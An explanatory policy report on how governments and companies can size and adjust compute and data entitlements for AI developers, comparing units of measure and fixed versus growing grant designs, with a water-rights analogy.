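# Setting and adjusting compute and data entitlements for AI developers

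## What a compute or data entitlement is and who grants it

A compute or data entitlement is a defined amount of computing power or data that an artificial intelligence (AI) developer may use for a stated time and purpose, under stated conditions. "Compute" means the processing power used to train and run AI models. Governments grant entitlements when they give a university time on a public supercomputer or license the export of chips to a foreign firm. Companies grant them when they divide their own chips between research teams and paying customers. Under some proposed treaties, an international body would decide how large a computation any developer may run.

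An entitlement has five parts: an amount, a duration, a purpose, conditions and a clause on change. The first three set how much the holder may use, for how long and for what. The conditions are what the holder must do in return, such as report on its use or complete a safety test. The clause on change sets who may raise, lower or end the grant, when, and on what evidence. For example, a university laboratory might receive 200,000 chip-hours on a public supercomputer over twelve months to train a weather model, provided it publishes the results. If the terms contain no clause on change and the laboratory runs out of hours in month nine, it has no claim to more, even if its results are good.

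### Provision and permission

An entitlement is a provision when the grantor supplies the resource, as with the laboratory's supercomputer time. It is a permission when the developer could buy the resource on the open market but the grantor limits how much it may buy or use, as with an export licence. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, refers to both when it says that governments can "subsidise or limit access to compute".

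The difference between provision and permission matters most when a grant grows. Under provision, a bigger grant costs the grantor money, which is a problem for the finance ministry when the grant is public. Compute is also rivalrous, meaning that only one user can occupy a chip at a time, so a programme that cannot buy more chips has to take the extra hours from another applicant. Under permission, the developer pays for its own chips, so a bigger grant costs the grantor no money but loosens a restriction that somebody thought necessary. Growth in an export quota, for example, is a problem for the security services.

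Some schemes would combine the two. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes a "compute reserve". A government, or several together, would buy most or all of the newest AI chips at market price, then resell or lease them at a pace it chose. In the paper's example, the reserve reviews the evidence every six months. When it finds that AI is moving too fast for society to adapt, it fills only half of each order and holds the remaining chips for at least another six months. Nobody has built such a reserve. It would need a great deal of capital, its stock would lose value as better chips arrived, and its managers would have unusual power over an industry.

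One reason for a government to provide compute rather than money is that cash may not buy the chips in a tight market. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), the largest cloud companies were heading for nearly $700 billion of capital spending that year, and the industry was still not buying enough compute to meet demand. However, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge, many economists prefer cash transfers to transfers in kind.

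### FLOP, GPU-hours, training and inference

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic step, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. The total number of FLOP is the usual measure of a computation's size. A GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour (GPU stands for graphics processing unit, because these chips were first used for computer graphics). GPU-hours measure how long someone had use of the chip, and a badly organised job can take many hours while doing little arithmetic.

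Nvidia's H100 chip is the usual reference for measuring compute. It performs at most about 990 trillion operations a second, and Sastry and colleagues assume that a training run achieves 30 per cent of that, so one GPU-hour yields roughly 10¹⁸ FLOP. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 19 million GPU-hours. That would cost about $100 million at the cloud prices they use. Conversions are usually less exact than this because chips and their rate of use both vary. For fleets of mixed chips, analysts count in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would give the same performance.

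Training is the computation that produces a model. The developer passes large amounts of text or other data through the model and adjusts its internal numbers until its predictions improve. Inference is running the trained model to answer a question or carry out a task. A training run takes far more compute than a single answer, but popular services produce enormous numbers of answers. Sastry and colleagues therefore judged that most AI compute went to inference, citing an estimate by Amazon's cloud division that inference made up 90 per cent of its workload.

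Developers also spend heavily on experiments that never become a product. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies' spending on research and development (R&D) compute with the estimated cost of the final runs that produced their released models. The final runs accounted for 9.6 per cent at OpenAI in 2024, and for 12.3 per cent and 22.6 per cent at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. The sample is small, and the figures measure money, not FLOP. Even so, the size of an entitlement "to train a model" could differ several-fold depending on whether trial runs count against it.

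### Why compute can be allocated at all

Unlike talent or algorithms, compute is allocated in measured amounts. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is governable because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because few suppliers make it.

Large compute clusters can be detected because of their size. A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and the largest data centres cover several football fields. But finding the building does not reveal what the chips are computing, and most data centres run ordinary work alongside AI. A grantor who wants to check a limit on training will also need records from the operator.

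Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip controls who uses it. A developer must own chips or rent them, and an owner can cut off a renter's access. Information is much harder to withhold. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the encryption algorithm RSA. Compute is also quantifiable. Anyone can count chips and look up their speed, memory and bandwidth, and cloud companies already record chip-hours for billing.

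When the paper appeared, TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips using lithography machines from ASML, and Nvidia held over 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre GPUs. Nvidia's share is a weaker guide to who supplies AI chips now that Google and Amazon use their own designs on a large scale. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that at the end of 2025 a single Amazon campus in Indiana held Trainium2 chips, designed by Amazon, equivalent to about 500,000 Nvidia H100s for the AI company Anthropic.

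A grantor can enforce a limit on the amount used only if it can measure use, and an end date only if it can cut off access. Both are harder for data than for compute. Sastry and colleagues rate compute high on detectability, excludability, quantifiability and supplier concentration. They rate data medium for excludability and quantifiability and low for detectability and supplier concentration. A user who has downloaded a dataset can copy it at almost no cost, and may still have the copy, and a model trained on it, after the entitlement expires. Grantors of data therefore depend on contracts, intellectual property and criminal law, or on terms that keep the data on their own machines.

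The paper uses the four properties to derive three capacities that compute gives a government. Visibility is the ability to know who is developing and using advanced AI. Allocation is the ability to influence which systems get built, when, and by whom. Enforcement is the ability to respond when someone breaks the rules. Granting an entitlement is a form of allocation, but the grantor also needs visibility to tell whether the holder has exceeded it, and enforcement because the holder would otherwise have little reason to stay within it.

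The paper acknowledges that allocation is "a blunt tool". Allocation works only if the grantor knows in advance which developers and projects will do good and which will do harm. Central control of compute is also prone to capture by the companies it is meant to restrain. Several of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI, and Heim and colleagues, writing about the paper, call suspicion about this "healthy".

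### What inference has changed

The 2024 account mostly treated training as the stage at which a model gains its abilities, and inference as the stage at which those abilities reach users. That division is now less clear, because a developer can get better results from an unchanged model by letting it reason for longer, or by having it try many times and keeping the best attempt. *More compute, more capability*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, tested this with AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in many steps. Raising the limit on how much compute an agent could use changed both its measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it could solve.

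*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass, but only 10²⁴ in one that uses more compute at inference. This exposes a gap in regulation based on training compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP of training, and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required reports above 10²⁶. Neither attached any duty to inference. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* also suggests that the assumptions behind such thresholds, including California's, may be breaking down.

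Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, against 2.6-fold for compute capacity. But at Anthropic, a leading developer, less than a third of the $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to serving customers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). For 2025, Epoch AI had put the split at $4.1 billion for R&D and $2.7 billion for inference, so the customers' share seems to have fallen.

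R&D spending is a poor proxy for training because research also uses inference. Developers run models to generate artificial training data, and Denain and Wu describe reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, as "inference-heavy".

The purpose clause of an entitlement can be hard to write, because a grant "for training only" assumes that an outsider can tell training from inference. At present that is often possible, since clusters that serve customers need constant internet traffic, while training clusters mostly read data stored on site. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cautions that the two workloads may grow more alike, and that the distinction may then no longer be a reliable basis for governance.

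### The grantors

Public compute programmes provide computing time, mainly to researchers and smaller firms that cannot afford it at market prices. Examples are the National AI Research Resource in the United States, the AI Research Resource in Britain and EuroHPC in the European Union. Export licensing offices decide whether companies may sell advanced chips abroad, as the US Commerce Department has done for chips bound for China since October 2022. Domestic regulators have mostly allowed large training runs but attached duties to them, though some proposals would require a licence to use that much compute.

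Treaty bodies that would grant compute entitlements have only been proposed. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) discusses a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit. The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a twentieth of the estimate for GPT-4, and require developers to declare runs above 10²². Public authorities grant data entitlements by issuing permits to use a named dataset, such as health records, for a stated purpose and period. Courts can also order a company to share or license data, for instance as a remedy in a competition case.

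Companies also grant compute, and the biggest developers get much of theirs this way. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent their chips from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026). Google assigns about half of its AI compute to its cloud business and divides the rest between its AI laboratory Google DeepMind and other internal uses. *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* (Constantin, 2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reported that Google had capped Meta's use of its Gemini models because it could not supply the capacity Meta wanted. Meta told staff to economise and moved work to its own model.

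### The central question

Frontier developers' compute needs grow very fast. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity rose from about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to about 1.7 million two years later. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the growth of training compute for frontier language models at fivefold a year. At that rate, a developer that receives 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough for this year's model, will need 10²⁶ next year and 5 × 10²⁶ the year after to keep pace. A public programme that promised to keep up would have to increase the developer's allocation fivefold a year, while the total computing power of new chips grows only 2.5-fold a year. A regulator that had set the original figure as a limit would be asked to allow a run five times as large as the one it had judged acceptable. The grantor therefore has to decide whether to fix the amount at the start or provide for it to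 grow, and if it can grow, what proof an increase requires.

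## Choosing the unit in which the entitlement is measured

A grantor has to choose a unit before it can say whether a grant is fixed or growing, because a grant can stay constant in one unit while growing in another. For example, a laboratory that receives 200,000 GPU-hours every year gets more computation each time its host installs faster chips. The main candidates are FLOP per training run, GPU-hours, chips, megawatts of power, and money.

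If a grant stays at the same number, what a developer can do with it usually grows, for two reasons. Better hardware gets more FLOP out of an hour, a watt or a dollar, and better methods and data get more capability out of each FLOP. Suppose hardware gains multiply the FLOP per unit by *h* each year, and better methods and data divide the compute needed for a given capability by *a*. After *t* years, a constant grant can do what would have taken a grant (*h* × *a*)ᵗ times as large at the start. Counting in FLOP removes *h* from the formula, but none of the five units removes *a*.

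### FLOP per training run

A run's FLOP total does not depend on how long the run takes or which chips it uses. FLOP per second, by contrast, measures the speed of a chip. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares the FLOP total to the distance a car has travelled.

A developer can calculate the total in two ways. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (an internal number that training adjusts) for each token, or word fragment, of training data, so a model with 70 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens of data takes about 10²⁴ operations (FLOP). The developer can also multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed they achieve, and the seconds they run. An inspector with access to the chip records can use the second calculation to check the first.

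A regulator can apply a FLOP limit before training starts, because the developer already knows the planned size of the model and its data. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives this as a reason for not limiting capability directly. Nobody can measure what a model can do until it exists, and by then it may be too late. MIRI's draft treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.

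The time a cluster needs to reach such a cap depends heavily on how close its chips run to their peak speed. The draft treaty would start monitoring clusters at the size of 16 H100s. MIRI gives a figure of about 730 days for 16 H100s to perform 10²⁴ operations, which assumes that every chip runs at its peak of 990 trillion operations a second the whole time. At 40 per cent of peak, the same cluster would need about 1,825 days. Sixteen of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips, also at 40 per cent of peak, would need only about 720 days, so a monitoring rule that counted chips without regard to type would soon miss much faster clusters.

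### How a constant FLOP cap loosens

Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a developer capped at 10²⁴ FLOP could after two years reach a capability that would have taken 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the start. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) expresses the same rate in chips: a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024.

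The threefold figure covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from general data. Most newer estimates are higher. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. They found faster gains than earlier work had, but their results were broadly consistent with it. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* surveys estimates from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its author's best guess, which includes the later stages of training, is tenfold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

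MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest recent estimates of algorithmic progress. It measures how quickly the minimum compute used to reach each level of capability fell between 2023 and 2025. The median decline across levels was 16-fold a year, and an average with subjective weights was about 60-fold. At the low end, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, estimates progress of 2.23-fold a year by extrapolating the results of small training experiments to 10²³ FLOP.

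| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | What a 10²⁴ FLOP cap allows after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated | 2.23-fold | 5 × 10²⁴ |
| Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 9 × 10²⁴ |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 10²⁶ |
| MIRI, median | 16-fold | 2.6 × 10²⁶ |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | 3.6 × 10²⁷ |

The rows do not all measure the same thing. MIRI's study looks at catch-up, meaning how cheaply developers can reproduce a capability that somebody has already reached. That is the relevant quantity for a cap set below the frontier, but some of the saving may come from distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. If a cap bound everybody, developers could still distil the large models that already existed, but there would be no new ones to learn from. I'd expect—

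though nobody has tested it—the savings to shrink over time.

Efficiency gains also depend on the scale of training. Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a hundredfold gain at small scales, whereas Ho and colleagues had estimated a 22,000-fold gain for 2012 to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues attribute much of the gap to methods that save more compute as training runs grow, such as the switch from older networks to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Under a cap, runs cannot grow, so developers would miss that part of the gain. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this loss with hypothetical numbers, in which a threefold yearly gain shrinks to 2.5-fold when the new methods have to work with the previous year's compute. Davidson guesses that the real effect is also small.

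Restricting research on algorithms would only partly slow the drift. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained combinations of model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. The combined gain is about 1.9-fold a year, though it was measured at a scale 100,000 times smaller than the cap in MIRI's draft treaty. The treaty also includes controls on research, but MIRI expects these to limit improvements in data only "to some extent".

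A fixed number of FLOP can train a more capable model each year, but it also falls further behind the frontier. Frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year, so after two years a fixed grant is a twenty-fifth of its original size relative to the largest runs. The same figure therefore becomes a looser limit for a regulator worried about dangerous capability and a smaller grant for a university trying to keep up with industry.

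### GPU-hours and chips

GPU-hours are the easiest unit for operators because job-scheduling software already logs them. An outside auditor can compare those logs with the number of chips installed. The terms should specify whether idle time counts, since a developer may reserve chips that then wait for data or repairs. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies report idle compute as a separate category, including spare chips and new racks not yet in service.

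A chip count limits a developer's capacity at any one time, while GPU-hours limit its use over a period. One chip running all year supplies 8,760 GPU-hours. Inspectors can count chips on site or trace them through sales records, but a count does not measure how heavily the developer uses them.

The amount of computation that each unit represents changes with the hardware. The table compares three generations of Nvidia chips by the company's ratings for 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training, and assumes that jobs achieve 30 per cent of peak speed. The last column uses Epoch AI's allowances for overhead, which multiply the chip's own power by 1.82 to include the rest of the server and then by 1.14 to include cooling and other building loads.

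| Chip | Operations per second | Chip power | FLOP from 200,000 GPU-hours | H100-equivalents per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 trillion | 400 W | 0.7 × 10²³ | 380 |
| H100 | 990 trillion | 700 W | 2.1 × 10²³ | 690 |
| GB200 (per GPU) | 2,500 trillion | 1,200 W | 5.4 × 10²³ | 1,010 |

Moving from H100s to GB200s multiplies the value of a GPU-hour by 2.5 and that of a megawatt by about 1.5. With a further threefold gain each year from methods and data, a laboratory whose host switched after two years could then do as much with the same 200,000 GPU-hours as it could have done with about 4.5 million H100-hours at the start.

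Counting in H100-equivalents removes most of the drift caused by changing hardware, but the holder's share of the world's compute still falls as the total grows. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates growth of about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* puts the total at 15 million in January 2026. An entitlement to 100,000 H100-equivalents was then about 0.7 per cent of the world's stock, and another year of 3.3-fold growth would reduce it to about 0.2 per cent.

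### Converting mixed chips into one unit

An analyst converts a mixed fleet to H100-equivalents by multiplying the number of chips of each type by that type's performance relative to an H100 and adding the results. Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* counts 226,324 A100s as 71,362 H100-equivalents, a ratio of 0.315. By the ratings in the table, a company with 10,000 A100s, 5,000 H100s and 2,000 GB200s has about 13,200 H100-equivalents.

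"Performance" is hard to define because chips do more operations per second when the numbers are shorter, so a simple count of operations favours low-precision work. One correction is Total Processing Performance, which multiplies peak operations per second by the length of the numbers in bits. Epoch AI uses it to compare prices. Even this measure can produce two values for one chip. By Nvidia's ratings, a GB300 is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s in 8-bit arithmetic, but about 3.8 if the analyst uses its 4-bit speed.

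Memory also matters, because a chip running a large model often waits for data from memory. IFP, a US think tank, describes Nvidia's H200 as essentially an H100 with more memory, so the two count as equal in a ratio based only on arithmetic. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) therefore compares chips by memory and communication between chips as well as by speed. This choice of measures is why Epoch AI found much faster growth in capacity for running agents than in compute.

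Software can change the ratio after a chip has shipped. Tom's Hardware's *InferenceMax AI benchmark tests software stacks, efficiency, and TCO* describes a test suite that runs every night to track such changes.

A grantor that keeps its conversion ratios private can enlarge or shrink an entitlement without disclosing the change, and a company that chooses its own ratios can understate its use. Dean and Larsen propose that companies publish their ratios with each compute disclosure, perhaps every two weeks, and that a third party audit the result. Updating the ratios creates a problem because it changes how much of an existing grant the holder has used. The grantor can avoid this problem by dating each table of ratios and stating whether it applies to current grants or only to later ones.

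### Megawatts

Power is the unit an outsider can check with the least help from the developer, because grid operators and utilities know how much a site draws. That makes it attractive for allowances under a total cap. The industry also uses power in contracts. Peake notes in *AI Chip Architectures* that OpenAI and Meta have each committed to 6 gigawatts of AMD's chips.

The terms of an entitlement set in megawatts must specify where power is metered. One megawatt supports about 1,430 H100s if it covers only the chips, 785 if it covers the servers, and 690 if it covers the whole building. The amount of computing a fixed entitlement allows grows more slowly when it is set in megawatts than in GPU-hours, because newer chips use more power as well as doing more work. A limit in megawatts also rewards efficiency, since a developer can do more computing within it by improving cooling or replacing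 old chips. However, metering power does not show what the chips are computing.

### Money and credits

An entitlement set in money is easy to audit and lets the holder choose the hardware that suits its work, but it is hard to predict how much compute the money will buy. Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49 per cent more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation. With a further threefold gain each year from better methods and data, a constant budget for buying chips could, after two years, do work that would have cost about 20 times as much at the start.

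The gains were uneven, however. Performance per dollar rose only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200. Performance per dollar also varied by buyer. At the end of 2025, a dollar spent on GB300s bought 2.33 times as much performance as one spent on H100s, while a dollar Google spent on its own TPU v6e chips bought 5.88 times as much. Part of Google's measured advantage arises only because Epoch AI counts what Google pays its manufacturing partners instead of a market price.

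The value of credits for using finished models changes even faster. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology. A credit scheme therefore has to specify whether recipients are entitled to a sum of money or a quantity of use.

### Disputes over what to count

Developers and regulators disagree on what "training compute" includes. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run and leave out test runs and later refinement. The EU AI Act counts all the compute used to improve a model before deployment, including fine-tuning and synthetic data generation.

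A measure that leaves out post-training, the refinement that follows pre-training, can miss most of the difference between two models. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly equal results from pre-training but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. MIRI's draft treaty caps post-training separately at 10²³ FLOP, including for models that existed before the agreement.

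When a developer trains a model on synthetic data from another model, the rules must settle how much of the teacher model's training compute to count against the developer's entitlement. DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019, kept 97 per cent of the capabilities of its larger teacher for 3 per cent of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. Counting only the student's training leaves out the teacher's compute, on which those capabilities depended. But if 50 students learn from one teacher, counting the teacher's whole training against each of them counts the same computation 50 times. A workable rule might count the compute used to generate the data against the student and treat access to a powerful teacher as a separate condition.

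A limit on training compute does not cover inference-time compute, which can substitute for a large amount of training, as Ansari's example showed. Counting all inference would distort the measure in a different way, because the total for a popular service would mostly measure the developer's number of customers. A grantor could instead count only the inference that the developer uses for its own research, and separately limit how much compute a model may use on a single task.

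The simplest way around a per-run cap is to split a run. A developer limited to 10²⁴ FLOP could train a model with 9 × 10²³, save it, and start a "new" run from the saved copy with the same amount again. A cumulative count prevents this by including the compute used to train every model from which the new one descends. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 instead treated a fine-tuned covered model as a new model if the fine-tuning used more than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and as a derivative of the original if it used less. Any law with such a threshold needs to specify whether successive rounds of fine-tuning are counted together. Even a cumulative count doesn't combine the compute of specialist models that a developer trains separately and then has work together.

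### Measuring prediction error instead

A limit on what a model achieves would not loosen as methods improve, as a limit on compute does. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that developers base common limits partly on pretraining loss, the error a model makes when predicting unseen text. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a researcher at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, who considers this "directionally much better than just compute" because efficiency gains drive so much of AI progress.

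*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that a limit on loss would miss the improvement from GPT-4o to o3, because loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Such a limit could also encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning. And OpenAI measured its loss on its own code, so outsiders cannot repeat the test.

The published figures suggest that past rates of drift are a poor guide to future ones. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculated that OpenAI's log-perplexity, a form of the same measure, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Larger training runs also reduce loss, so this sevenfold acceleration is not a direct estimate of how fast a FLOP cap would loosen.

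### Which unit suits which purpose

For a cap meant to prevent dangerous models, cumulative FLOP per model is the best of these units, because a regulator can apply it before training and new chips do not loosen it. The cap would need regular review and a separate rule for inference. A formula that lowered it automatically would have to assume how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. Epoch AI's range is twofold to fiftyfold a year, so after two years the caps set by the low and high ends would differ by a factor of 625.

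GPU-hours on a named type of chip suit public research programmes better. The host can promise hours it has, and the applicant can run a small test job to work out how many hours it needs. If the host replaces the machine during the grant, it can convert the remaining hours at a published ratio.

Export quotas and limits on a company's total capacity are best measured in H100-equivalents, with conversion ratios that reflect memory and communication when the chips will mainly run models. Megawatts are a useful check on both, and may be the only practical unit where inspectors cannot enter the building. Money suits small firms that want to choose their own supplier, provided the grantor accepts that this fixes what it spends but not how much compute the firm gets.

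## Deciding whether a grant is fixed or can grow

After choosing a unit, a grantor has to decide how the amount may change during the grant. It can fix the amount to meet present need or set a larger fixed amount to meet forecast need. It can also index the amount to a published measure, give a share of a pool, release the grant in stages after reviews, or give an open-ended right to whatever the holder needs. Nobody can forecast compute needs well, and these designs differ mainly in who bears the consequences when the forecast is wrong.

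### Six designs and one worked example

Suppose a public programme has 100 million GPU-hours to give out in its first year, and this pool grows by 50 per cent a year. One holder needs 10 million hours in the first year, and its need doubles every year. All the hours are on one type of chip, so better hardware does not affect the figures. The table gives the amounts in millions of GPU-hours.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
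|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 100 | 150 | 225 | 337.5 |
| Holder's need | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| Fixed, for present need | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Fixed, for forecast need | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Indexed, at 49 per cent a year | 10 | 14.9 | 22.2 | 33.1 |
| 10 per cent share | 10 | 15 | 22.5 | 33.75 |
| Tranches, every review passed | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| Open-ended right | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |

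A fixed grant based on present need suits a project with a known end, such as training a single weather model. For the growing laboratory in the example, a fixed grant covers all of its need in year one but only an eighth in year four.

If the grantor forecasts the year-four need correctly and grants 80 million hours a year from the start, the holder never runs short in those four years. But the holder leaves 170 million hours unused in the first three years, more than a third of the pool's total for those years. Chip time cannot be stored, so an hour that nobody uses is lost. The host can lend the spare hours, but only to users who can give them up at short notice. Writing a rising schedule of 10, 20, 40 and 80 million hours into the grant could avoid the waste. The grant would still be fixed, because the amounts do not respond to later events, and it would work only if the forecast is right.

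An index raises the amount by a formula, so the holder does not have to prove anything. The table uses Epoch AI's estimate that a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49 per cent more performance each year. If hours become cheaper at that rate, the grantor's bill stays level. But if the grantor had instead indexed the grant to the world's AI computing capacity, which grows about 3.3-fold a year, it would owe the holder 359 million hours in year four, more than the whole pool. The terms also need to name a replacement in case the publisher revises or discontinues the measure.

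When a grant is a share of the pool, the grantor never promises more than it has. A holder with 10 per cent of the pool gets 33.75 million hours in year four, about 42 per cent of what it needs, and would get less if the pool shrank.

Tranches are parts of a grant that the grantor releases only after the holder meets a condition. Here the grantor might promise up to 80 million hours a year, starting at 10 million and doubling each time the holder passes a review. A holder that failed the second review would stay at 20 million. The reviewer cannot set the next amount by matching the previous year's use, because a holder with 10 million hours cannot use more than that, however much it needs. The grantor must also find the hours for later tranches, but in this example it does not have to reserve them from the start, because each increase takes between 20 and 36 per cent of the capacity that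 the pool gains that year.

The holder of an open-ended right gets 80 million hours in year four, about 24 per cent of the pool. Each year its need doubles while the pool grows by half, so its share rises by a third. By year nine it would be entitled to 2,560 million of the pool's 2,563 million hours. An open-ended right makes sense only when the grantor supplies the compute, because an export licence or a training cap that allowed a developer whatever it needed would not limit anything.

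### The case for fixing the amount

A fixed amount makes planning easier for everybody. The holder can schedule its work, the host can decide how many chips to buy, and other applicants can see what remains. A share is less certain because the holder knows its fraction but must wait to learn the size of the pool. But a laboratory whose need is doubling will run out of hours under a fixed amount, even though it knows exactly how many it will receive.

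Fixed grants also leave room for newcomers when the pool grows. If ten holders each start with 10 million hours, they use the whole pool in year one. With fixed grants, they use less than a third of it in year four, leaving 237.5 million hours for others. With 10 per cent shares, they would still hold all of it, and a laboratory founded in year two would get nothing even though the pool had more than tripled. A programme can prevent this by dividing only part of its pool into shares or by letting the shares expire, so the objection applies mainly to permanent shares of the whole pool.

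Cost control is a stronger argument, at least against open-ended rights. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, the holder in the example would cost the programme $20 million in year one and $160 million in year four. If the price fell in line with the 49 per cent yearly gain in performance per dollar, the year-four cost would be about $48 million, still more than double the year-one cost. An indexed grant or a share of a pool with a set budget also controls costs, so this argument does not rule out all growth.

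The last argument concerns how honestly holders report their need. When an increase depends on proof of need, a holder can benefit from exaggerating, for example by running low-value jobs to use up its hours. Allocating by past use creates the same incentive. A holder whose grant is fixed has no reason to do this after receiving it, but it has a stronger reason to exaggerate when applying. If the application is the only chance to ask, a laboratory that needs 10 million hours now and might need 80 million later will ask for 80 million. A formula based on an outside measure avoids both problems, but it ignores real differences in need.

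### The case for letting the amount grow

Research needs are hard to predict because most of the compute goes to finding out what to do, as OpenAI's spending in 2024 showed. Before a final training run, a developer does experimental runs to learn which large run is worth the money. Epoch AI says these are often called "derisking runs". The developer cannot list them all a year ahead. A supporter of fixed grants could reply that every research budget has this problem and that scarcity makes researchers choose. A modest reserve for unexpected requests may be enough if somebody is willing to release it.

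A second reason to let a grant grow is that a university receiving the same number of FLOP each year quickly falls behind the frontier, as calculated in the previous section. Sastry and colleagues list hardware and algorithmic progress among the problems for compute controls and recommend that governments review the controls periodically. The same progress is a reason to lower a safety cap, however, because a constant cap loosens as methods improve. A cap may therefore need a clause that allows reductions and does not promise growth.

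Allowing revision also protects both sides from a bad first estimate. In the example, the forecast of 80 million hours assumes that need doubles each year. If need grows by 50 per cent a year instead, the holder needs 33.75 million hours in year four, and more than half of its grant is still idle. If need triples each year, the holder needs 270 million, and the grant covers about 30 per cent of it. An annual review would limit either error to about a year's growth. But requests for revision usually come from holders with too little. Those with too much have no reason to report it, so the total granted will tend to rise unless the reviewer can also reduce grants.

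A grantor can combine designs to meet several of these objections. It might guarantee the holder 10 million hours a year plus a fifth of the capacity the pool has gained since year one. The holder would receive 10, 20, 35 and 57.5 million hours in years one to four. No other user would lose hours it already had, and four-fifths of the growth would remain open to others. The holder would still be 22.5 million hours short in year four.

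### An analogy from water: sizing a right for future needs

The US Supreme Court had to choose between several of these designs when it divided the lower Colorado River. The analogy with compute is limited because a river's flow does not grow by 50 per cent a year. But the case is unusually useful because the Court and its adviser explained why they rejected the alternatives, and the Court revisited its decision 20 years later.

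Arizona sued California over the river in 1952, and the federal government joined the case to claim water for five tribal reservations. Simon Rifkind, the special master who heard the evidence for the Court, wrote in *State of Arizona, complainant v. State of California* (1960) that fixing the tribes' rights at their present use would defeat the purpose of reserving water for the future. Arizona wanted the rights to vary with the tribes' population and needs.

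One way to do this was to grant an open-ended right. Rifkind objected that it would put every later user's water "in jeopardy of the uncertain and the unknowable". Investors would hesitate to finance an irrigation project if a growing reservation could take its supply. The government would also struggle to plan works for the reservations, because it could not know how much water they would legally have. The other way was to forecast each reservation's ultimate needs and grant that amount. This removed the uncertainty, but if the forecast was too low, the tribes would lose the difference.

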